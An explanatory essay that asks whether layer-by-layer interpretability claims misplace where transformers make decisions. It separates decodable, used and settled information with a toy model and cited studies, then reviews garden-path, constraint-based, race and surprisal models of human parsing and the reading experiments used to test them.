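# Do layer-by-layer accounts of transformers misplace where decisions are made?

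## Transformer layers, garden-path sentences and what counts as a decision

A garden-path sentence has an opening that suggests a reading that a later word rules out. For example, in "After the politician signed the bill was ...", readers usually take "the bill" to be what the politician signed until they reach "was". That verb needs a subject, and only "the bill" is available, so the sentence must mean that after the politician signed, the bill was, say, on its way to the printers. People tend to slow down at a disambiguating word like "was". Since the 1970s, psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have used that slowdown to investigate when readers choose a grammatical structure and whether meaning and context affect their first choice.

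We can give the same words to a language model and ask where it makes the choice, too. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Researchers who study the insides of these networks often answer with a layer number. This is a layerwise claim, a claim that some kind of processing, or a decision, happens at a particular depth in the network. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies a model picking moves on a game board and reports that interventions "locate the decision in late layers", at layer 25 of 28. *For What Reason?* (2026) has a LLaMA model choose between "able" and "unable" after a "so" or a "yet". It puts the decision around layer 15 and holds that later layers "merely transmit" it. Whether either claim is right depends on what a decision is, which is hard to discuss without knowing what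 a layer does.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a position in the text, and each position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then updates these vectors in turn. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) arrange the resulting vectors in a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. The model they use, Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. If every word of "After the politician signed the bill was" is one token, the grid has 7 columns and 34 rows, or 238 vectors, before the model generates any words.

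The running vector at a position is the residual stream. A layer adds to it and leaves the rest in place:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The two additions happen in order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

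where *h* stands for the vectors, Attn for attention and MLP for the feed-forward block (the formula leaves out a rescaling step). So the feed-forward block works on a vector to which attention has already contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. At "bill", an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel) compares a "query" computed from the vector at "bill" with a "key" computed from the vector at each position it can attend to. The head converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors. This is how information about "signed" can reach "bill". The feed-forward block applies the same transformation to each position separately. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original size.

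Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 20 equals the starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Something added at layer 3 stays readable at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, even if no layer ever uses it, and this causes much of the trouble with layerwise claims.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, use these probabilities to see which reading a model favours. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" starts the main clause. They also replace the verb with "rejected",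 which needs an object and forces the comma reading, or "arrived", which cannot take one. The small model Pythia-70m gave more probability to the comma than to "was" in ambiguous sentences of this type, and "arrived" reduced that bias only to about zero. Comparing two next tokens is a rough measure, as Hanna and Mueller admit, since a reading can continue in many other ways. The model also puts some probability on both continuations, so identifying a "decision" involves choosing what to compare.

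Transformers differ in which tokens they can use to compute the vector at a given position. BERT, an older model used in much of the early research on layers, uses the whole sentence, so its vector for "bill" can reflect the later word "was" from the first layer on. GPT-style models use only the current token and earlier ones, so their vectors at "bill" cannot reflect "was". Hanna and Mueller rule out BERT-type models as models of word-by-word reading because they have access to later words.

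In a GPT-style model, the vectors at "bill" also never change once computed. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, illustrates the consequence with "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". When "ran" arrives, the model has already computed the vectors at "the deer" with the deer as the thing hunted, and later tokens can still attend to those vectors. Any correction has to appear at "ran" or after it. A claim about where such a model makes a decision therefore needs to give a position as well as a layer. In comparisons with human readers, position corresponds to time passing from word to word, while depth corresponds at best to the time a reader spends on a single word.

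### Staged or interactive, serial or parallel

People often confuse two questions about reading. The first is whether processing is staged or interactive. In staged processing, each step uses only its own kind of information and finishes before the next begins, so a reader might work out the grammar and then the meaning. In interactive processing, several kinds of information jointly shape a result while it is forming. The second question is whether parsing, the building of a grammatical structure, is serial or parallel. A serial parser keeps one reading of an ambiguous sentence at a time, while a parallel parser keeps several.

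All four combinations are possible. Boland and Cutler, in *Interaction with autonomy*, discuss the fragment "The evidence examined ...". It can grammatically continue as "The evidence examined the book" or "The evidence examined by the lawyer was informative". Only the second makes sense, because evidence does not examine things.

| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged** | Grammar alone builds the simpler structure, with the evidence doing the examining. Meaning then rejects it and the reader starts again. | Grammar alone builds both structures. Meaning then picks the one with the lawyer. |
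| **Interactive** | Grammar and meaning together lead straight to the structure with the lawyer, and the reader never builds the other. | The reader holds both structures, and grammar and meaning together raise or lower the strength of each from the start. |

Psycholinguists have defended most of these combinations. Lyn Frazier's model is staged and serial, Gerry Altmann and Mark Steedman's is parallel with a grammar-only first step, and "constraint-based" models are interactive and parallel. Fewer models are clearly both interactive and serial. Strongly interactive models qualify, since they build only the most plausible structure. The "unrestricted race" model comes close, since earlier context can bias a race between analyses and the reader keeps only the winner. Vosse and Kempen's *In Defense of Competition During Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2008) still classes it as syntax-first,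 because the first analysis of the newest word doesn't use that word's meaning.

The labels have caused confusion. Boland and Cutler point out that parsing researchers used "interactive" and word-recognition researchers used "autonomous" for models with basically the same design, in which a lower level proposes several candidates and a higher level selects one. Parsing researchers counted any use of higher-level information in the choice as interaction, while word-recognition researchers counted it only if it changed which candidates were proposed. Boland and Cutler suspect that each camp mostly chose its label to contrast with the model that then dominated its field. Altmann and Steedman called their own model weakly interactive, but it is in the staged row above because its proposing step uses grammar alone.

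Serial and parallel parsing are hard to distinguish by behaviour. Lewis (2000), in *Falsifying Serial and Parallel Parsing Models*, considers a serial reader who takes one reading 60% of the time and the other 40%. That reader's results, averaged over many trials, show traces of both readings, much as a parallel reader's would. Language models are easier to study here because a researcher can inspect the vectors from a single run. Hanna and Mueller did so and found internal features for both readings active together, which favours the parallel answer. Their finding doesn't settle whether parsing is staged or interactive, since grammar alone could have produced both readings. Layerwise claims such as "grammar early, meaning late" concern this second question.

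### Decodable, used, settled

"The model has decided by layer 15" can mean at least three things. The answer may be decodable at layer 15, meaning that someone with a suitable tool can read it out of the vector. It may be used there, meaning that what the layer does with it affects the output. Or it may be settled, meaning that later layers no longer change it.

A toy model with five layers shows how much these can differ. Suppose it has read "After the politician signed the bill", and consider only two numbers in the vector at "bill". The *cue* records the verb as +1 for "signed", which can take an object, or −1 for "arrived", which cannot. The *score* is the comma's score minus the score of "was", so the model predicts a comma if this number is positive after the last layer. Both numbers start at zero.

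| Layer | What the layer adds | Cue | Score | Token ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 to the cue, from the verb | +1 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | −3 to the score, whatever the verb | +1 | −3 | "was" |
| 3 | twice the cue, to the score | +1 | −1 | "was" |
| 4 | +3 to the score, whatever the verb | +1 | +2 | comma |
| 5 | half the current score, to the score | +1 | +3 | comma |

The answer is decodable from layer 1, because the cue is enough to predict the final token. The model uses the cue at layer 3, the only layer that reads it. Flipping the cue to −1 after layer 1 or 2 changes the final score to −3, which gives "was"; flipping it after layer 3 leaves the comma as the output. The answer settles at layer 4, where the comma takes the lead for good. Three researchers using different methods could therefore report layers 1, 3 and 4 as the place where this model decides, and each would have measured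 a real property of the model.

When the same model is run on "arrived", the scores are 0, −3, −5, −2 and −3. "Was" leads from layer 2 onwards, so the answer looks settled before any layer has used the verb, but this early lead is only a default that happens to be right. Flipping the cue after layer 2 would still change the output, so a stable prediction does not show that the relevant computation is over.

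Real networks show similar gaps, though the evidence varies in quality. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations and asked where it represents how expert its partner is. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal vectors, did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for chance. They then compared two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their vectors to the model's run on one of them. At layer 8 this had almost no effect on a readout at the last layer (0.01 on a scale where 1 means that the whole difference came through). At layer 36 the effect was 0.86. That is a large gap between where expertise can be decoded and where it is used, but the readout was itself a probe for partner expertise, at a depth where such probes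 did barely better than chance. The effect on the model's predicted next tokens is perhaps a better guide. Adding the difference at late layers changed about one in three of the five most probable tokens, while adding it at layer 8 changed almost none.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, report a similar gap for emotions in a 28-layer model. Pushing the vectors towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle of the network as at layer 27, where their probe read emotion best. That ratio is not a like-for-like comparison, because they pushed four layers at once in the middle and only one at layer 27. The four-layer push raised the joy score by 0.55, compared with 0.02 for the push at layer 27. Pushing layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, with an interval that just includes zero. The middle of the network may well still be the more effective place to push.

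Information can also affect a model's answer where a probe barely detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

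Token position is a further complication. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "Texas" could be decoded both at "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt. Across 40 pairs of such questions, swapping the state at the city's token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while the same swap at the last token did so at most 8% of the time. So the model computed the capital from only one of the two positions where the state was decodable.

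*PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token ranked first at layer 10 may not be settled, because later layers can displace it. Measures meant to find the moment of choice can also disagree. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) tracked one kind of choice with three readouts over 30 items and got median onsets at layers 4.5, 11 and 15.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, the researchers replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a run on another board. At layer 25, this produced the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, but at layers 13, 17 and 21 it changed nothing. That is good evidence that by layer 25 the answer position holds what the output depends on. It does not show that the model worked out the move there, because earlier layers could have worked it out at the board's own positions and attention could have copied it across. The output comes only from the last position's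 final vector, so replacing that vector must transfer the answer no matter where the model computed it. The claim in *For What Reason?* has a different problem, because the paper also finds attention heads in layer 22 that push the prediction towards "able" and so do more than pass the answer on. The answer may have settled by layer 15 while later layers were still adding to it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to separate information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. They add that a successful intervention shows that a component matters without showing what it does. A network can also use an answer before that answer has settled, as the toy model does between layers 3 and 4. Evaluating any layerwise claim therefore requires identifying which of the three senses the method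 measured and checking whether the researchers reported that same sense.

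## Staged and interactive models of how people parse

Psycholinguists also disagree about what counts as a decision. In serial models, a reader commits to one structure at each word, while in parallel models, the reader only leans towards one, more or less strongly. The models therefore make different predictions about which words slow a reader down. These differences are easiest to see when each model is written as a procedure.

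### The garden-path model

Lyn Frazier's model builds one structure at a time. It takes in words in order, with their grammatical categories (noun, verb and so on), and attaches each one to the tree built so far. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, give two rules for choosing where a word goes. Under minimal attachment, the parser adds as few new nodes (points in the tree that stand for a word, phrase or clause) as the grammar allows. Under late closure, it attaches new words to the phrase or clause it is already working on, if it can.

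Their fragment "The city council argued the mayor's position ..." could continue with "forcefully", which makes the position the object of "argued", or with "was incorrect", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The object reading attaches "the mayor's position" directly to the verb phrase. The other reading needs an extra clause node in between, so a parser following minimal attachment chooses the object reading. If the next word is "was", the parser has nowhere to attach it and must revise.

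Under late closure, a reader of "Since Jay always jogs a mile ..." adds "a mile" to the verb phrase that is still open, as the object of "jogs". This is correct if the sentence continues "this seems like a short distance to him" but wrong if "seems" comes straight after "mile". The same error occurs in "After the politician signed the bill was ...", where "the bill" is first read as the object of "signed".

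Meaning enters at a second stage, where a "thematic processor" checks whether the structure is plausible and can prompt a revision. Changing "The evidence examined ..." to "The witness examined ..." should therefore leave the first structure unchanged, though it may change how quickly the reader recovers from it. The model attributes the difficulty of garden-path sentences to revision.

That work varies a lot. Frazier and Rayner propose that the parser uses whatever clues the breakdown provides, rather than starting the sentence again or retracing its steps one by one. In "The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy", the words "would not" lack a subject, and a suitable noun phrase stands right before them. Inserting one clause node fixes the tree. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the verb "fell" also lacks a subject, but the tree contains no free noun phrase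 that could serve. The earlier words already make sense together, so nothing points back to the real mistake at "raced". (The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.)

The best-known argument for a parser that ignores meaning at first comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor argued that perceptual systems, including the one for language, are "encapsulated", meaning that each draws only on its own limited store of information and not on everything else the person believes. One reason was speed, since almost any belief might bear on what a sentence means, and searching them all would be slow, while a system with a small store can run automatically. Another was that perception has to be able to register things people do not expect. Fodor's standard illustration was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look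 unequal after the viewer has measured them. Similarly, a listener needs to be able to hear that a man bit a dog, even though the reverse is more likely.

Memory provided a further motive, since a parser that keeps only one structure has less to hold.

These are good reasons to think that some part of parsing is encapsulated, but they better support the view that grammar alone generates the candidate structures than Frazier's stronger claim that grammar alone chooses among them. Boland and Blodgett (2001), who work within the rival constraint-based tradition, keep the generating step encapsulated for a reason close to Fodor's. They argue that if the surrounding discourse could stop the grammar from generating a structure, people would be unable to parse a sentence that did not suit its context. In their account, discourse can only help select among the structures the grammar has already generated.

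Frazier's claim also covers only a reader's initial choice. Fernanda Ferreira and Charles Clifton, who defended the model in 1986, stressed that a modular parser can still use meaning eventually. To refute the model, an experiment has to show that meaning affects reading early enough, but the theory does not specify how early in milliseconds.

### Constraint-based models and the competition algorithm

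In constraint-based models, information other than grammar affects parsing from the start. *The Lexical Nature of Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg, 1994) argues that people resolve ambiguous structures with the same mechanism they use for ambiguous words. "Examined", for instance, can be a past tense ("the lawyer examined the book") or a participle ("the book examined by the lawyer"). A reader who settles on the participle has largely settled on the structure. If the two choices are one, frequency, plausibility and context should affect the choice of structure just as they affect the choice between two senses of "bank".

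McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998), in *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints) in On-line Sentence Comprehension*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Each cue gives some support to each reading, and each cue has a weight. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Normalise each cue, so that its support for the readings adds up to 1.
2. For each reading, take the weighted sum of its support from all the cues. This is the reading's activation.
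3. Feed the activation back to the cues, so that each cue's support for a reading grows in proportion to that reading's activation and the cue's weight.

In symbols, with *S* for the support that cue *c* gives reading *a*, *w* for a cue's weight and *I* for a reading's activation:

$$\hat S_{c,a} = \frac{S_{c,a}}{\sum_b S_{c,b}}, \qquad I_a = \sum_c w_c\,\hat S_{c,a}, \qquad S_{c,a} \leftarrow \hat S_{c,a} + I_a\,w_c\,\hat S_{c,a}$$

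Suppose there are two cues, each with a weight of 0.5. Cue 1 favours reading A by 0.8 to 0.2, and cue 2 favours reading B by 0.7 to 0.3. One full cycle, plus the start of the next, looks like this:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 1, normalised | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cue 2, normalised | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Activation** | **0.55** | **0.45** |
| Cue 1 after feedback | 1.02 | 0.245 |
| Cue 2 after feedback | 0.3825 | 0.8575 |
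| Cue 1, normalised again | 0.806 | 0.194 |
| Cue 2, normalised again | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| **New activation** | **0.557** | **0.443** |

Reading A has gained less than one percentage point. But a larger lead brings it more feedback, which increases the lead further, so the gains grow for a while. Even cue 2, which initially counted against reading A, eventually supports it.

Competition stops when one reading's activation reaches a criterion, which falls as the cycles pass:

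criterion = 1 − (step size × number of cycles)

The criterion falls to reflect the limited time readers spend on a word before moving on. With a step size of 0.01, the example above stops after 16 cycles. If the cues agree, at 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.2, it stops after 5. If they cancel out exactly, at 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.8, both readings start at 0.5 and receive equal feedback. Normalising then removes the gain, so both stay at 0.5 until the criterion falls to that level, which takes 50 cycles. The model treats reading time as a linear function of the number of cycles, so balanced cues should produce the slowest reading.

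McRae and colleagues applied this to pairs such as "The crook arrested by the detective was guilty ..." and "The cop arrested by the detective was guilty ...". Crooks are more likely than cops to be arrested, which favours the correct reading, in which the detective makes the arrest. The researchers measured this "thematic fit" by asking people how common it is for a crook, for example, to arrest someone or to be arrested. They took the other cues from text corpora. In one corpus sample, 92% of sentences with openings like "The crook arrested" continued as a main clause, which favours the reading in which the crook makes the arrest. The word "by" favoured the correct reading, since it introduced the person doing the action in 99 of 124 cases.

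They set the weights using a task without time pressure, in which people completed fragments such as "The crook arrested ...". They then searched for the weights that best reproduced people's answers. These were 0.51 for the main-clause bias, 0.37 for thematic fit and 0.12 for the verb's usual form. To simulate reading, they scaled these three weights down to leave a quarter of the total for "by", which readers saw together with the verb.

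With average values for each cue, the correct reading starts at about 0.52 for sentences like the one about the crook and 0.35 for those like the one about the cop. The crook's cues are almost balanced, so the model predicts a long competition at "arrested by". The cop's cues clearly favour the wrong reading, so competition at "arrested by" is short and readers have difficulty later, at "was guilty". A helpful noun should therefore make the reader *slower* at first. An experimenter who expected it to speed up reading straight away could easily take this result as evidence that the reader had ignored the noun.

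The same mechanism can also imitate the garden-path model. McRae and colleagues applied only the main-clause bias at "arrested by" and added the other cues one region later. This version predicts no slowdown at "arrested by" for the crook and a large one at "the detective". People's reading times were closer to the predictions of the version without the delay. The comparison is useful because both versions use the same cues and differ in when those cues take effect, which is what the dispute over staging is about.

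As its designers acknowledge, the algorithm starts with both readings available and does not model how the reader generates them. Grammar alone could generate them, as Boland and Blodgett propose, so even a very good fit to reading times would support only the claim that readers choose between structures interactively.

### The unrestricted race model

The garden-path model claims that the reader adopts one structure and that only grammar influences which one. Van Gompel, Pickering and Traxler (2001), in *Reanalysis in sentence processing*, kept the first claim and dropped the second. In their unrestricted race model, the possible analyses of a new word start forming at the same time, and any kind of information, including plausibility and earlier context, can speed one of them up. The reader adopts the first analysis to finish and has to reanalyse if later words rule it out, much as in Frazier's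 model.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that a sentence that stays ambiguous is read faster, on average, than one that later rules out a reading, because the winner of the race can vary from trial to trial. In "the bodyguard of the governor retiring after the troubles", either man could be the one retiring. Suppose the two readings are equally likely to win and reanalysis takes 100 milliseconds. If the sentence later requires one particular man, half the trials need reanalysis and the average delay is 50 milliseconds. If the sentence never rules out either man, whichever reading won is acceptable and there is no delay. With an 80/20 bias towards the governor, the average delay is 80 milliseconds for a sentence that requires the bodyguard, 20 for one that requires the governor and still zero for one that stays ambiguous.

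So the race model predicts that a sentence that stays ambiguous will be easier than one that turns out to have a single reading. In Frazier's model, late closure always attaches "retiring" to "the governor", so only a sentence that requires attaching it to "the bodyguard" should cause trouble. Competition models seem to predict that the ambiguous sentence will be harder, because its cues stay in conflict. Van Gompel and his co-authors found the pattern the race model predicts, including in sentences with no initial bias, and took it as evidence against both rivals.

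There are two reasons for caution about that argument. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008) point out that readers may not commit to a reading when nothing forces them to, in which case an ambiguous sentence is easy because the reader has skipped some of the work, which has little to do with a race. And Green and Mitchell, in *Absence of real evidence against competition during syntactic ambiguity resolution*, ran detailed simulations of a leading competition model and found that its predictions differed markedly from the ones its critics had attributed to it. This may be partly because McRae and colleagues' algorithm carries activations forward from one region to the next, so a reading that gains an advantage in one region keeps it in the next, and the competition may be over before the words that an experimenter measures. It is risky to derive predictions from a model like this without running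 it.

### Ranked-parallel models and surprisal

Frazier and Rayner argued against parallel parsing in general because, if readers keep both structures, one should not be harder to recover than the other. Ranked-parallel models explain the difference by assuming that readers keep several structures but prefer some to others. Readers then have difficulty when a new word changes which structure ranks highest, or when it requires a structure that ranked so low that they have dropped it.

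Lewis raises a problem for this answer, using two sentences from Janet Fodor and Atsu Inoue. "Have the soldiers marched to the barracks tomorrow" is very hard to understand because it begins like a question and turns out to be a command. "Have the soldiers marched to the barracks, would you" is also a command, but it is much easier to understand. Both sentences have the same words up to "barracks", so a ranking based on those words must be the same, and the command reading should be equally available in both. Lewis concludes that ranked-parallel models also need some form of reanalysis that responds to the particular word that causes the trouble. His evidence is readers' intuition, though few English speakers would dispute it.

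Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, took parallelism to its limit. His parser keeps every structure compatible with the words so far and never reanalyses. Each structure has a probability, which comes from how often its grammatical rules occur in a corpus. The total probability of the structures still in play is the prefix probability, and each new word can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The size of the drop gives the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

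$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}) = \log \frac{\text{prefix probability before } w_i}{\text{prefix probability after } w_i}$$

Hale proposed that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. In his small grammar for "the horse raced past the barn fell", no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit. "Fell" has 5.9 bits, or a probability of about one in sixty, because it rules out the structure in which the horse did the racing, which held most of the probability until then.

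Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. He defined a word's difficulty as the amount by which it makes readers change their beliefs about the sentence's structure, and measured that change by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose three complete structures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next word rules out the first. The word had a probability of 0.4, because only the other two structures contain it. Their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each grows by the same factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, to 0.75 and 0.25. The relative entropy is the average logarithm of that growth factor, and here every surviving structure has the same one:

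$$0.75 \log_2 2.5 + 0.25 \log_2 2.5 = \log_2 2.5 \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

That is exactly the surprisal of a word with probability 0.4. The same proof works for any number of structures, provided that context outside the sentence does not change at the same moment.

Under surprisal, unlike competition, balanced evidence in itself adds no difficulty before the disambiguating word arrives. Suppose a reader at "After the politician signed the bill" gives the correct reading a probability of 0.1, and "was" begins half of the continuations under that reading. "Was" then has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 4.3 bits. If the two readings start out equally likely, the figures are 0.25 and 2 bits. Balance therefore makes the disambiguating word easier for a reader who would otherwise have favored the wrong reading. A word that fits both readings gets probability from both, so Levy's account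 also allows ambiguity to speed up reading.

Surprisal theory has trouble with the most severe garden paths. Hale's parser never loses the correct structure, yet many people fail to find it in the sentence about the horse. Lewis concludes that such failures rule out any parser that always keeps every structure. Levy allows for a parser that keeps only some structures, and his equation still holds approximately if those structures carry most of the probability. Such a parser could lose the correct structure, but surprisal alone does not explain how a reader would recover it.

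The theory also doesn't specify the order of processing. Levy describes surprisal as a "causal bottleneck", because the structures in a reader's head affect predicted difficulty only through the probabilities they give to words. Two parsers that assign the same probabilities therefore lead to the same predictions, even if one works out the grammar before using meaning and the other uses both together. Researchers can test surprisal with probabilities from a language model that has no explicit grammar, but a close match between surprisal and reading times cannot show whether human parsing is staged.

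### What each model predicts

The table assumes that other causes of slow reading, such as long or rare words, are equal. The entry for balanced cues under competition describes a region where the conflict is unresolved.

| Model | During the ambiguity | At the disambiguating word | When the cues are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden-path | No cost from having two possible readings | Slow if the word rules out the structure that the two attachment rules chose | Makes no difference to the first choice, so only one of the two outcomes is slow |
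| Constraint-based competition | Slow if the cues conflict, fast if they agree, even on the wrong reading | Slow if the new cues oppose the leading reading | Slowest reading, because neither side pulls ahead |
| Unrestricted race | No cost from having two possible readings | Slow on the trials where the wrong reading won | Either outcome is slow on about half the trials; a sentence that stays ambiguous is easier |
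| Ranked-parallel | Little cost while the ranking stays the same | Slow if the top reading changes; failure if the reader has dropped the right one | Both readings stay available, so readers should recover either |
| Surprisal | Each word costs as much as its improbability, with no extra charge for ambiguity | Slow in proportion to the word's surprisal | Moderate cost for either outcome; words that fit both readings can be easier |

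## The reading experiments that tried to separate the models

Nearly all of these experiments compare an ambiguous sentence with a slightly altered version that is unambiguous. For example, "The defendant examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable" contains a reduced relative clause, which leaves out the words "who was". If the experimenter puts those words back, nobody can think the defendant did the examining. The extra time people spend reading the shorter version is the ambiguity effect. The experimenter then changes something else, such as the noun, and checks whether the effect changes too.

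In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each new word or pair of words, and the computer times the presses. Eye trackers give several measures for the same stretch of text. First-pass time runs from the moment the eyes enter a region until they leave it in either direction. Go-past time runs until the eyes leave the region to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words. The two measures can give conflicting results, which matters for the most contested result below.

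### Animacy and reduced relative clauses

McRae and colleagues describe an early test that Rayner, Carlson and Frazier ran in 1983. People read "The florist sent the flowers was very pleased" or the same sentence about a performer. In both, "sent the flowers" means "who was sent the flowers". Performers are more likely than florists to receive flowers, so a reader who uses plausibility from the start should do better with the performer. But first-pass times at "was very pleased" were still longer than in control sentences, and the performer helped only in total reading time. Frazier's model predicts this pattern because it lets plausibility help only with repairing a misreading.

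Florists also receive flowers, though, so the difference between florists and performers is slight. Ferreira and Clifton (1986), in *The independence of syntactic processing*, used a stronger cue. They compared "The witness examined by the lawyer ..." with "The evidence examined by the lawyer ...", since evidence cannot examine anything. If readers use meaning to choose their first structure, "evidence" should remove much of the extra reading time at "by the lawyer". The extra time was about the same for both nouns. Readers also slowed down at "examined" after "evidence", so they had apparently noticed the clash and still taken "examined" as the main verb.

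Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Garnsey (1994), in *Semantic Influences on Parsing*, suspected that Ferreira and Clifton's result came from their materials. An inanimate noun doesn't always rule out the main-clause reading, since a car can tow something. They repeated the experiment with nouns and verbs that made such a reading difficult, kept the critical words on one line of the screen, and added control sentences with verbs like "stolen", which can only be participles. In two eye-tracking experiments, only the animate nouns caused clear difficulty. When they analysed individual items, they found that inanimate nouns caused no difficulty if they fitted the verb well as the thing acted on, while those that fitted poorly behaved much as Ferreira and Clifton's had.

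That seemed to favor the constraint-based side until Clifton, Traxler and colleagues (2003), in *The use of thematic role information in parsing*, found disruption in ambiguous sentences with both kinds of noun. The disruption occurred whether or not readers could glimpse "by" while still looking at the verb, and whether their verbal working memory was high or low. Tily, Fedorenko and Gibson (2010), in *The time-course of lexical and structural processes in sentence comprehension*, explain how the two results fit together. First-pass times agreed with the 1994 finding, and the slowdown for inanimate nouns appeared in go-past times. Clifton and his co-authors attributed that slowdown to a separate, purely structural first stage. But go-past time includes rereading, so it would be odd for the earliest stage to show up only there, and a later survey of eye-tracking results by Clifton, Staub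 and Rayner found few other cases where the two measures differed in this way.

The difficulty that remained with "evidence" is also less damaging to constraint-based models than it first seems, because a helpful noun still has to compete with the main-clause bias. Trueswell reported in 1996 that inanimate nouns removed the difficulty only with verbs whose "-ed" form is usually a participle, and Ferreira and Clifton's verbs were strongly biased towards the past tense. The competition algorithm even predicts that a helpful noun will slow readers at the verb, as "evidence" did.

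McRae and colleagues tested that prediction with self-paced reading, using nouns that referred to people in both conditions so that animacy could not explain the result. In sentences like "The crook arrested by the detective was guilty", the ambiguity slowed reading by 61 milliseconds at "arrested by" and 32 at "the detective", but not at "was guilty". In sentences like the one about the cop, it slowed reading by 24 milliseconds at "arrested by" and by over 40 in each of the two later regions. The slowdown came early for the helpful noun and late for the unhelpful one, as the algorithm had predicted from weights fitted to a different task.

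Zhang and Witzel (2021), in *The interaction of semantic information and parsing biases*, tested 32 people with a newer method, the "maze" task, in which the reader picks each next word over an unsuitable alternative. At "by", ambiguity slowed readers by 237 milliseconds after "the defendant" and by 89 after "the evidence". Zhang and Witzel concluded that meaning cannot override the structural preference and only makes recovery easier. But at "examined", people were 270 milliseconds slower in the ambiguous sentence about evidence than in its control. The competition algorithm produces this pattern, a large early slowdown and a small later one, when the noun is helpful. The baseline is also a bit suspect, because after "the defendant" people chose "examined" 159 milliseconds faster in the ambiguous version. The data, like much of the animacy literature, can support either account.

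### Verbs that cannot take an object

A verb's subcategorisation is the set of phrases it can combine with. "Arrive" takes no object, "visit" usually takes one, and "see" can take an object or a whole clause. This information is grammatical but specific to individual words, so a parser that starts from categories like noun and verb might not use it at first.

Ferreira and Henderson (1990) examined sentences that are ambiguous until a later verb appears, such as "Mary saw the girl drank some water". If readers use their knowledge of the first verb immediately, they should have less trouble when that verb usually introduces a clause. Ferreira and Henderson ran an eye-tracking experiment and a self-paced reading experiment, and found that verb information did not affect the parser's first step. Other results were mixed. According to McRae and colleagues, Garnsey and colleagues found that the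 plausibility of the noun as an object had rapid effects when the verb took objects and clauses about equally often, but not when the verb strongly preferred one of them, perhaps because a strong preference already resolves most of the ambiguity.

The most extreme version of the staged claim is that readers attach an object even to a verb that cannot take one. Mitchell reported signs of this in 1987, and van Gompel and Pickering later found them with eye tracking. In "After the dog arrived the vet ...", readers slowed at "the vet", as though they had tried to make the vet the object of "arrived".

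*The Parser Doesn't Ignore Intransitivity, After All* (Staub, 2007) tested this claim with three eye-tracking experiments. If readers first ignore the verb's restrictions, they should slow down after any intransitive verb because they have wrongly taken the next noun as its object. If they use the restrictions immediately, any slowdown must have another cause. The first experiment reproduced the slowdown, even with verbs that never take an object. The second traced it to the missing comma between the clauses, which disrupts reading whether or not readers misanalyse the noun. The third used relative clauses, where a noun appears before the verb it might be the object of. Readers had trouble when the noun was an implausible object for a verb that sometimes takes one, but Staub found no such trouble with verbs that never do. Together the experiments removed most of the support for a parser that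 overlooks intransitivity, though the third relies on failing to find an effect.

*Hyper-active gap filling* reports a different result for sentences with relative clauses. In one eye-tracking experiment, readers spent longer on an intransitive verb where the grammar would have allowed the earlier noun to be its object than where the grammar blocked this. Transitive verbs showed no such difference. The proposed explanation is that readers set up an object position before they know whether the verb can take an object, then have to abandon it when the verb can't take one.

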